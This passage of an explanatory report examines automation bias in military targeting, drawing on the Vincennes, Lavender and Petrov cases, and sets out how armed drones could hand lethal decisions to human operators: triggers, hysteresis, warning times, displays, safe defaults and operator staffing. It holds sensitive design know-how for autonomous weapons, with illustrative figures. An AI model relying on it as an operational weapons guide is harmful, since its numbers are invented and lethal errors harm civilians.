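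In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, "extensively tested" aid | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, aid "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
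| Changed answer, AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |

(The paper's summary statistics put the overall rates about twice as high, at 23 and 14 percent, with a similar gap between the groups.)

The cadets kept their own answers more often and paid attention to how well tested the aid was. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust and think training may be the reason. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were much better at the task, and people who are right three times in four have less reason to change their minds. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" but that it "shows the path forward".

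The cadets' attention to testing is also worrying, because the "extensively tested" aid in the experiment was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets could not have known this, and outside a laboratory it would be sensible to prefer the tested system. Still, the people who took the label most seriously were relying on something that carried no information. If a competence signal stays high over a desert where the classifier is failing, well-trained operators may defer to it the most.

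Other recent work gives mixed results. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 pictures of skin blemishes, each with an AI's cancer score and a reliability score for how closely the picture resembled the AI's training data. The reliability score is effectively a competence signal. Some cases were meant to make the two scores conflict, such as one with a cancer score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11.

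The participants' trust did not become better calibrated as they went through the cases. Warning them beforehand that small changes to a picture could make the AI err made some difference, but which cases they saw mattered much more. Everyone saw the reliability score, so the study cannot show whether people would have done worse without it. The participants never learned which diagnoses were correct, so it is unsurprising that experience didn't help. Officers who choose targets often don't learn whether their decisions were correct either.

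In a 2026 study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL), Army aviators complied with automation more when their mental workload was higher. Their stated trust in the automation was not enough to predict how they used it. An operator who is alerted during a firefight is therefore likely to be inclined to accept what the machine proposed, even if they sounded sceptical in training.

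A person working with a machine can still do better than a person alone. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. The error rate therefore fell by 9.2 percentage points, and bias accounted for a little under 2 points of what was left. That makes the AI worth using on the kind of scans it was built for. But a handover happens when conditions differ from those the machine was built for, so it makes more errors and there are more for a biased person to copy.

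### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner, Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles and shot the airliner down.

According to the Navy's inquiry, tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system show the aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at some 380 knots, with its transponder sending a civilian code. But in the last minutes, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up as it approached the ship. They had already labelled it an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attached it to the airliner. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio calls. One officer warned that it might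 be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's correct output. In their account, Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overrode it. The inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis measured the height, speed and code correctly but people had to work out what the aircraft was. The large screens did not show altitude, so to find out whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number off a small display, wait, and read it again. The crew may have missed the correct data rather than rejected it.

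The inquiry suspected that stress had played a major part, along with the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. A Canadian experiment in Bryant's summary found a mild version of this effect. Twenty-eight reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to shoot. When their instructions told them to expect a threat, they reported more hostile figures and mistook friends or civilians for enemies slightly more often.

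The commander of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in a gunfight, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. So the data were good enough for a person to reach the right answer, and the two crews probably judged the aircraft differently because one was under more pressure.

The Vincennes shootdown alone cannot show that people are usually worse judges than machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines both this Navy incident and one in which an Army Patriot crew hit a British Tornado. The Patriot crew made the opposite mistake to the Vincennes crew, by believing a false label. Together the two cases undermine the assumption that handing a decision to a human makes it safer. The Vincennes crew had a few minutes, reliable instruments and full authority to hold fire, which is more than many handover plans would give the operator.

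### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army had largely treated Lavender's output as an order in the first weeks of the war. Some said they spent 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. As Keating recounts, the magazine reported that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

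At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people the software reportedly marked would not have been militants. Checking for a man's voice or face catches only the cases in which it has led the army to a woman. The check would miss most of the usual mistakes the officers described, which included police and civil defence workers, men who shared a militant's name, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

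The Israeli army disputes this account and says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the conditions in international law and army rules. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

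No outsider has seen the records that could settle the matter, such as how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected. A rule that analysts must check independently does not prove that they did so in October 2023. The officers were anonymous and spoke about particular units and weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, careful reviewers would have rejected about one in ten, so a rejection rate near zero would show that the review caught few of the errors.

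If Kahn and colleagues are right, Lavender is a poor example of automation bias, because the analysts were working to an error rate their commanders had accepted in advance rather than trusting the system too much. This matters for the handover because a competence signal can help an analyst who overtrusts a tool, but it won't change the decision of a commander who already knows the error rate and accepts it.

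### When a human adds something

People who want humans to keep the final say often think of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported the launch of several American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more missiles, he knew that the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also had a few minutes to think, and nobody stopped him from disagreeing with the computer. People remember the case because he was right, but if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the warning.

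Petrov had information that the satellite system lacked, and without that a second opinion is worth little. The chance that a machine's mistake gets past a reviewer is

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(human wrong, given that the machine is wrong)

The machine is wrong on 40 percent of the unfamiliar objects. If the analyst errs 12 percent of the time regardless of the machine's answer, both are wrong on 4.8 percent of the objects. If the analyst instead copies the machine half the time and otherwise errs 12 percent of the time, the analyst is wrong in 56 percent of the cases the machine gets wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12), and both are wrong on about 22 percent of the objects. The officers who planned to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake were lucky that someone looked beyond the report.

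The reviewer also needs to know what the output is based on. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong* gives the example of software that counts frequent changes of phone number as a sign that someone in Gaza is a combatant. Civilians there often change numbers because they have lost a phone or their service in the fighting. An analyst who sees only a name and a score can't tell that the label depends on these changes, and so can't discount it for that reason. Similarly, an infrared picture contains no colour, which matters if paint is the only visible difference between an ambulance and an army lorry.

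Extra time helps only if the person can use it to learn more. Three minutes may change the decision if a drone can circle for a view from another side, but probably won't if the person has only the same blurred frame to look at. Practice has to include unexpected failures, because the pilots who did well in rehearsed emergencies often struggled when one came without warning.

For some tasks, no human can take over in time and decide better. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because correcting the flight computer by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. A handover in the last seconds before impact can do the same.

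Finally, the person has to be free to refuse. BrainFacts also describes hiring research in which people became less biased towards the AI's advice when they saw several separate ratings instead of a single score. Reminding them that the final decision was theirs did not reduce the bias, and a formal duty to decide may not reduce it in a targeting officer either. Some officers who spoke about Lavender recalled constant pressure to produce more targets. Analysts in that position have to explain the delay when they reject a name but usually hear nothing more about the names they approve.

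## How designers could build the handover

Designers can choose when an alert comes, what the operator sees and what the weapon does in the meantime, but they can't remove the pressure on an officer to approve targets. The design has six steps, and engineers have tried versions of most of them, usually on cars, ships or robots. No public test appears to have covered all six together with people who operate weapons.

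| Step | What the designer has to choose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which readings start a handover | Tests with naval crews, but of a system that takes work away from people |
| Stability | When the machine gets control back | Tests on a robot, between two control programs |
| Warning time | How early to alert the operator | Tests with drivers |
| Display | What the operator sees, and in what order | Tests of single features with pilots and drone operators |
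| Safe default | What happens if nobody answers | Mostly proposals |
| Return and record | Who restores the machine's authority | Proposals |

### The trigger

The simplest trigger hands the decision to a human when the competence signal falls below a threshold, such as 80 percent. The signal can stay high where the classifier does badly, so designers can add simple checks that don't depend on the classifier. The limits in this table are invented.

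| Check | Example of a limit | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the target record | 30 days | A naval building that has become a school |
| Viewing angle of the sensor | 10 degrees from the angles used in testing | A failure like the one General Simpson described |
| Terrain and weather | Only types that testers have covered | Snow, dust or a town |
| Sensor health | No blocked lens, no lost navigation signal | A damaged camera |

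The designer then has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the competence signal catches 70 percent of real problems and the terrain check catches 60 percent, independently, and each raises a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary cases. If either one can start a handover, the drone catches 88 percent of problems and raises a false alarm in nearly 10 percent of ordinary cases. If a handover requires both, false alarms drop to 0.25 percent, but the drone catches only 42 percent of problems. For lethal decisions, letting either one start a handover is usually better, because a missed problem can kill someone and a false alarm mainly takes up an operator's time. But operators' time is limited, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload.

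A trigger also needs more than a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed framework for robots, lists what designers should write down for each check: the assumption behind it, the measurement and how often it updates, the limit, the response and its deadline, and the person responsible for resolving the problem. For the terrain check, the software might compare the drone's position with a map every second and withdraw permission to attack within a second of crossing a town boundary. The framework also warns that monitors can fail, for example when their information is out of date or a service goes down. A designer can allow for this by treating a missing reading as a failed check.

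Robots that ask for help offer a partial model. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), robots that plan with a language model ask a remote operator for help only when something goes wrong, such as a failed grasp. A fully autonomous version kept making new plans after such failures but stalled without recovering. A robot can often detect a failed grasp, but a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank gets no such feedback before the attack. The drone therefore has to hand over the decision based on the conditions it faces, without waiting for a failure.

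A handover can also begin when the machine is confident. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which the machine only recognises that a situation raises a moral question and leaves the answer to a person. An armed drone could hand over whenever it detects people near a vehicle, even if it is 99 percent sure that the vehicle is a tank. This would partly meet the objection that a confident machine never hands over, though the drone still has to detect the people.

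The closest military tests moved work in the opposite direction, from an overloaded crew to the machine. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a warship system that sets the level of automation separately for each "track", meaning each aircraft or vessel on the display. The system estimates overload from signs including the number of tracks, how many are hard to identify, how slowly the operator responds to alerts, and how far the operator's picture of the situation differs from the machine's. De Greef and Arciszewski found that reaction times alone were a poor guide, because the times varied widely and important events were rare. In a trial with eight members of the Dutch navy, the adaptive version clearly improved performance but made no difference to reported workload or trust. A related paper, *Adaptive Automation Based on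 an Object-Oriented Task Model*, reports a 60 percent efficiency gain with eight naval officers.

Setting the level track by track would suit a handover too, because the system could pass one strange vehicle to the operator without passing on all the others. But a designer who uses both kinds of trigger has to give the competence trigger priority. Otherwise, in a sandstorm, the competence trigger would pass decisions to the operator, and the overload trigger would soon pass them back to a machine that had just proved unreliable. The drones also have to hold fire on anything the operator can't get to.

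### Separate thresholds for giving and returning control

Like any measurement, a competence signal fluctuates. Suppose six readings, five seconds apart, are 78, 82, 79, 81, 77 and 83 percent. With a single threshold of 80, control would switch between the drone and the operator six times in half a minute, and the operator would never have it long enough to understand the scene. If the drone hands over below 80 and can regain control only above 90, control switches once. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop the boiler from repeatedly switching on and off.

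Designers can also impose a minimum wait. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, describe a delivery robot with two control programs. A learned program normally steers. A simpler one, whose behaviour engineers can analyse mathematically, takes over if the learned program's next move would leave the region from which the simpler one can recover safely. The learned program steers only if

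predicted next state is in the safe region, and t ≥ t_switch + T_d

where t_switch is when the simpler program took over and T_d is the minimum wait, or "dwell time". The wait delays only the return of control, so the safer program can always step in immediately. A weapon should follow the same rule, with no delay before it loses permission to attack.

The team tested this in simulation and in early field trials. A follow-up paper, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), gives the robot several simpler programs to choose from, partly so that it can recover faster. The software takes 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide which program should steer. A person needs many seconds to take over, so each unnecessary switch wastes far more time. A handover to a human therefore needs a wider gap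 and a longer wait. The drawback is that the operator stays busy after conditions have improved.

### Warning before the decision is due

Whether a handover is possible depends on how its stages add up. The figures here are only illustrative.

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The drone registers the problem and the alert reaches the screen | 3 |
| The operator understands the situation | 15 |
| The operator decides | 12 |
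| The operator acts | 2 |
| Total | 32 |

If the decision is due in 40 seconds, the handover fits with 8 seconds to spare. If it is due in 20, the operator will have only 2 seconds left to decide and act after taking in the scene. The drone should not rely on an answer in that case, and the designer must choose in advance what it does instead.

A fixed warning time will often be wrong. In driving research, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) found that a uniform 7-second budget often failed to meet drivers' needs, especially in complex conditions. An operator can probably take in a lone vehicle on an open road faster than one in a crowded street. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites evidence that drivers take longer to resume control when they have longer to do it, so a longer warning adds less safety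 margin than the extra time it gives.

The 2 seconds for acting cover only the press of a button. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), people took between 3 and 10 seconds to gain manual control of a robot after it stopped. If a drone operator needed as long to take manual control before flying round for another view, the total would rise to between 35 and 42 seconds, and the slowest operators would miss the 40-second window before they had seen anything new.

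To gain time, the drone can send an alert while its competence is still falling. Its software can estimate when the signal will reach the threshold:

time to threshold = (current reading − threshold) / rate of fall

Suppose the signal is at 95 percent and falling by half a point a second, with an attack due in 60 seconds. If the software waits until the signal reaches 80 percent to alert the operator, 30 seconds remain for a handover that needs 32. If it extrapolates the trend and alerts the operator after 10 seconds, 50 remain. Alerting earlier causes more false alarms, because a passing cloud can also cause a brief dip. A designer could make false alarms less disruptive by sending only a notice at this stage, so that the operator starts watching the video but doesn't yet have to decide anything. Extrapolation doesn't help with a sudden fault, such as a cracked lens, because there is no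 trend to detect beforehand.

Designers can also use distance to time the handover. The Dutch naval system acts when an unidentified aircraft or ship comes within a set range. To give the crew 32 seconds, the system has to send the alert when an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is still at least 8 kilometres from the point where they must decide.

The operator's alertness also matters. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system, tested on 14 people, that estimates vigilance from brain signals and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation to match. A drone could use such an estimate to alert a drowsy operator earlier, if soldiers were willing to wear the headset.

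These times become useful to a buyer once they are in the contract. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, presents example requirements that a NATO research group drafted. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. Each project has to fill in the bracketed value. A project could write "enough time for 95 of 100 trained operators, with three other alerts in the same hour" and then test whether the system meets it.

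### What the operator sees

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says an alert should tell the operator the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left, which is a lot to read in 15 seconds. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers research on remotely operated ships, warns that when the level of automation changes, data can arrive faster than operators can process it, and they may miss a narrow window for retaking control. Designers therefore have to choose which information to show first.

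The raw evidence is probably the best thing to show first. Horvitz and colleagues cite research showing that the order of information alone could sway intelligence analysts' conclusions. If the screen opens with "armoured vehicle, 91 percent", the operator will probably look for a gun barrel. The designer could instead show the video, ask the operator what it shows, and only then reveal the label. This takes a few seconds and delays information that may be correct, but a handover happens when there is reason to doubt the label, so the delay does less harm than usual. The naval system also keeps the human's and the machine's pictures of the situation separate and alerts the operator to differences.

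The screen should also give the reason for the doubt in words, because a score such as "competence 62 percent" doesn't help the operator judge the picture. An operator who reads "dust on the infrared camera" knows to rely on the ordinary video, and one who reads "no tests in towns" knows to distrust every label in the area.

Operators watching several drones also need to know what has just happened. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Scott and colleagues with two aids for people returning to their drones after an interruption: a short playback of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks. A 10-second playback would use two-thirds of the time available to understand the situation, so the bookmarks may be more practical when the decision is urgent.

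A countdown should show the time left and what the drone will do at zero. The buttons, such as "attack", "hold fire" and "look again", should be the same size, with none selected in advance. If "attack" is already selected, a hurried operator can authorise a strike by pressing one key, and the log will record the keypress as a decision.

Operators need some information before any alert sounds. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with unarmed robot dogs in virtual reality. The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight. Some also said human control should not require them to approve many of the robots' actions. A small, permanent status display would help with the first complaint, but only a trigger with few false alarms can deal with the second.

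### When nobody answers

Designers have to load the safe default onto the drone before take-off, because it has to work even if the link is lost. The default also has to do more than stop the drone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or holding something hazardous. An armed fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so its default might be to hold fire, climb, leave the town and circle over open ground until its fuel runs low.

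The drone also has to detect when the link is down. If the ground station sends a short signal every second, the drone can treat three missed signals as a lost link and go to the default without waiting 40 seconds for an answer. Even if an operator presses "attack" in time, jamming may delay the message until a different vehicle is in front of the drone. Each approval should therefore name one target and expire at the deadline.

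The designer can put other steps between the alert and the default. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe criticise rigid, one-time transfers of control. They propose a planned sequence that can pass a decision back and forth and change arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing a joint action. A drone could alert one operator, pass the alert to a second if the first didn't acknowledge it, circle to gain time and finally break off. In a 40-second window, the first operator would have only 8 seconds to acknowledge the alert, because the second would need the full 32.

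*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) describes software for groups with many drones and few people. The software carries a pending decision around the group until it gets human input or makes the decision itself. For a lethal decision, a designer would have to make the software hold fire instead of deciding by itself. Otherwise the drones would be most likely to attack on their own when the operators were busiest.

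### Returning control and keeping a record

When the signal has stayed above the upper threshold for long enough, the drone is ready to regain its authority, but it should not do so by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that a machine resume only once the problem is gone and someone has renewed its authority. The paper also proposes limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts. A tired operator may still renew the authority without checking, so a designer could first require a small test, such as having the drone label three vehicles that the operator has already identified. Any wrong label would be a good reason to refuse, although three correct labels would be only weak evidence that the drone had recovered.

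A handover also starts with a gap between the drone's alert and the operator's response, when each may be leaving the decision to the other. The framework therefore calls for a record of who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. For a weapon, the rule could be that the drone loses permission to attack when it sends the alert and the operator gains it only by acknowledging the alert, so nobody can order a strike during those few seconds.

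The record can show later whether an operator had 30 seconds to decide or 3, which affects who deserves blame. Engineers can also use it to adjust the design. If operators overrule the drone in 1 percent of handovers, either the threshold is set too cautiously or the operators are copying the drone's label. Engineers can tell which by checking a sample of cases where the right answer is now known.

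### A forest-trained drone enters a dusty town

Suppose engineers trained and tested a drone in forest, and it is now following a road towards a town. It is allowed to attack armoured vehicles on its own as long as its competence signal stays at or above 80 percent (an invented figure) and the terrain matches that of its tests.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Dust thickens, and the signal starts to fall from 94 percent by one point a second |
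| 5 s | The software projects that the signal will reach 80 in 9 seconds and sends the operator a notice |
| 15 s | The signal drops below 80, and the drone loses permission to attack by itself |
| 20 s | The drone crosses the town boundary, and the terrain check fails as well |
| 30 s | The drone labels a vehicle "armoured, 91 percent", which it could attack within the next 40 seconds, and requests a decision |
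| 33 s | The alert appears on the operator's screen |
| 48 s | The operator understands the situation |
| 60 s | The operator decides |
| 62 s | The operator presses "hold fire", 8 seconds before the deadline |

The screen first shows the video, the words "dust, no tests in towns" and a countdown. The operator sees a long vehicle with a flat roof and several people standing beside it, and enters "unknown". The label appears only after this answer. The operator can't rule out an armoured carrier, but the label comes from a classifier that has never been tested in a town, and the people could be passengers. If the operator had not answered, the drone would have broken off at 70 seconds and circled outside the town.

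A minute later a second vehicle comes round a corner, leaving 20 seconds before the drone would have to attack. That is too little time for a handover, so the drone holds fire and sends the pictures for someone to examine afterwards. If the vehicle is a missile launcher, it may get away.

The drone then leaves the town, and the dust thins. The signal rises above 90, falls back to 86 and climbs again, so the two-minute wait starts over. When the wait ends, the operator checks a few labels and restores the drone's permission to attack. The log records the video, the readings, the operator's first answer and the time of each step.

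The terrain check matters most if the competence signal is wrong. If the signal had stayed at 94 percent in the dust, the operator would have had no early warning, but the drone would still have lost its permission at the town boundary. A rule that required both triggers to agree would have let it attack the first vehicle. If the map had also been outdated and shown fields instead of houses, neither trigger would have worked.

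### Reducing autonomy by degrees

The drone in this example loses its permission to attack all at once, but a designer could instead reduce its autonomy in stages. *Assured autonomy* proposes three: crossing a limit first narrows what the system may do, repeated crossings switch it to a more cautious mode, and only lasting high risk requires a human's approval. For a drone, the early stages could allow fewer target types, slow the tempo and require a second look with another sensor.

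Suppose 100 possible targets come up during an hour of dust. If the operator has to judge them all and takes 29 seconds on each after the alert, the work takes 48 minutes. If the drone excludes every target type except heavy armour, 30 remain and the work takes about 15 minutes. The force leaves the other 70 alone, including some real threats.

A second sensor, like a human reviewer, helps less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose dust makes each of two sensors mistake 40 percent of buses for armour. They will both misidentify the same bus 16 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 28 percent of the time if the second sensor copies the first in half of cases. A radar that sees through dust therefore helps more than another camera.

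Some evidence supports a slower tempo. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes a study by Cummings and colleagues in which very frequent replanning by the vehicles' software raised operators' workload and worsened overall performance. It also describes an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let pilots switch between four modes, from manual control to broad commands called "plays". The results were promising, and the pilots wanted more freedom to mix modes within one task. But these pilots chose the mode themselves. When the machine changes it, the operator has to notice and remember which mode applies.

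More stages also mean more testing. Three lists of permitted targets, two tempos and an optional second look make 12 combinations, and testers would have to test each one in snow, dust and darkness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a reduced mode needs its own explicit limits, because a drone that is unreliable at full speed may be just as unreliable at half speed. An all-or-nothing handover is easier to test and to explain to a tired operator.

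A gradual rule can also turn out to be abrupt. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and an AI system planning a strike on air defences in a coastal city. The system's authority changed according to this formula:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

In the simulation, which had no human participants, the simulated operator's trust collapsed faster than the system could scale down its authority, and the authority then fell sharply. The formula has a more serious problem if trust and uncertainty both run from 0 to 1. With full trust and maximum uncertainty, it still raises the system's authority by at least 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, so an operator who trusts the system too much gives it more authority when uncertainty is highest.

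Scoring schemes that add up points have a similar weakness, because other criteria can outweigh high stakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, compiled 18 criteria for deciding whether AI should do a task alone, support a person or work back and forth with one. Uncertainty, changing conditions and high stakes count towards involving a person, while heavy workload and a need for scale count towards automation. They tried the scheme on nine scientific tasks, none of them military. The two researchers rating each task initially gave opposite answers for about a fifth of the scores. Photographing biological specimens was rated as high-stakes but still suitable for full automation, because it was simple and routine.

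That may be reasonable for photographs. In targeting, a designer can use such criteria to divide up the searching, tracking and sorting, but permission to attack needs a fixed limit that no other score can outweigh. While the dust lasted, the drone over the town could keep searching, more slowly and with a second sensor, but it would still need a person's approval to fire.

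## How commanders could run handovers in an operation

A handover can still fail if the alert reaches an operator who is busy with another alert or who isn't allowed to refuse the strike. Engineers can't solve either problem in the software. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that targeting can involve hundreds of people, so an order to "hand over to a human" doesn't specify which person. Before the operation, the commander has to decide who answers alerts, what that person may refuse, who may change the thresholds, and how much the force slows down when alerts become more frequent.

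### Who answers, and who may refuse

Suppose 20 drones each hand over three decisions an hour to one operator, for a total of 60. The operator may hold fire but has to call the commander before approving a strike. If a fifth of the handovers lead to a two-minute call, the commander spends 24 minutes of every hour on these calls. To reduce them, the commander could let the operator approve strikes on radar vehicles in open country and keep the decision on strikes near houses. The commander has to put this in the orders beforehand, because a drone that needs an answer within two minutes can't wait while people discuss who has the authority.

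An operator should be able to refuse an attack without anyone's permission. In American artillery crews, anyone who sees something unsafe can already call "check firing", and the guns stop. An operator's refusal could likewise take effect at once. Only a named superior who had looked at the same pictures could overrule it, and the log would show both names.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, supports much of this. Its advice comes from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. They want users to be able to slow a system down, override it or switch it off, and suggest that several operators review a targeting decision. The toolkit also warns that senior commanders may have less say than they think, because people made the important choices earlier, during development.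 For example, if the software can send an alert only to the drone's operator, a commander can't redirect it to someone with more time. The toolkit collects expert advice but doesn't test it, and it gives no staffing figures.

Commanders also need a rule for shift changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) includes an invented scenario in which an "agentic" system, one that plans and carries out several steps by itself, keeps a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force from one watch to the next. The system mixes its own inferences with what the sensors observed, so the relieving officer can't tell how far to trust the picture. An outgoing operator should therefore finish any open handover and tell the successor which alerts have come up and why.

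### Twenty drones and one operator

If each handover takes 45 seconds, including the entry in the log, the work in an hour is

20 drones × 3 handovers × 45 seconds = 2,700 seconds

or 45 minutes, which keeps one operator busy 75 percent of the time. That looks manageable, but alerts don't come at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before the operator starts on one is

wait = 45 × u / (2 × (1 − u))

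where u is the share of time the operator is busy. At 75 percent, the wait is 67.5 seconds. The drone in the last section's example needed an answer within 40. With half as many drones, the wait drops to 13.5 seconds, and with two operators sharing all 20 drones, it drops to about 4. A commander who wants fast answers therefore has to accept that operators will spend much of their time without a handover to deal with.

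If the weather changes and the alerts triple to 180 an hour, handling them would take 8,100 seconds of work each hour, or 225 percent of one operator's time. The operator can clear 80 an hour, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After half an hour, 50 alerts are waiting, and a new one would have to wait more than 37 minutes. In practice, the drones would have gone to their safe default long before then.

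The hourly figure understates the problem, because the same dust can reach all the drones within minutes. Suppose all 20 send an alert at once and each can wait two minutes. The operator finishes the first handover after 45 seconds and the second after 90, and the other 18 drones get no answer in time. A force that staffs for the average hour will have too few operators whenever one cause affects many drones at once.

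Copies of the same AI model also share its faults, so Richard and colleagues suggest buying from several suppliers. That would help when one model has a fault, but not when dust gets on every camera.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

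Waymo's cars coped for the first few hours. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and the answers came late. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

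Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty for 3,000 vehicles as of February, or one for every 43. If each request took 45 seconds, one worker could keep up with 43 cars only if each car sent fewer than about two requests an hour.

Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, notes that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. To clear a jam like that, someone has to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. An operator with 20 dust alerts has a similar problem and should be able to make one decision about the dust instead of a separate decision for each vehicle. The blackout also shows that a default that is safe for one machine can be dangerous for many. One drone can circle outside a town until somebody answers, but 20 drones in the same airspace may collide or run low on fuel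 at the same time.

### Four ways to cope with a surge

The table applies four remedies to the example with 180 alerts an hour.

| Remedy | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More operators | Three operators would each be busy 75 percent of the time; it would take ten to answer 20 simultaneous alerts within two minutes | Most of them have little to do on a normal day |
| Fewer active drones | With six drones, one operator is busy about 68 percent of the time | The force loses the other 14 |
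| Ranking the alerts | The operator answers the 80 most important each hour | The other 100 get no answer |
| A general pause | Nobody has to answer any alerts | Real targets escape |

The force could use image analysts at the same headquarters as extra operators. They would do their usual work until a surge began, and would then need a few minutes to understand the situation. They would miss the first burst but could help in the hours that followed.

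When staff rank alerts by possible harm, they have to consider what each system does if nobody answers. If a drone holds fire until someone answers, the delay does not endanger a family standing near the target, so the operator should first take the alerts where holding fire could get people killed, such as when a launcher is preparing to fire on a friendly unit. If a system carries on without an answer, as a ship's gun may have to, the alerts with civilians nearby should come first. Either way, the ranking should rely on facts the failing classifier did not supply, such as the distance to the nearest houses or friendly troops.

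A general pause is the quickest remedy and the only one that needs no extra people or sorting. The orders must exempt weapons that defend a ship or unit against incoming missiles.

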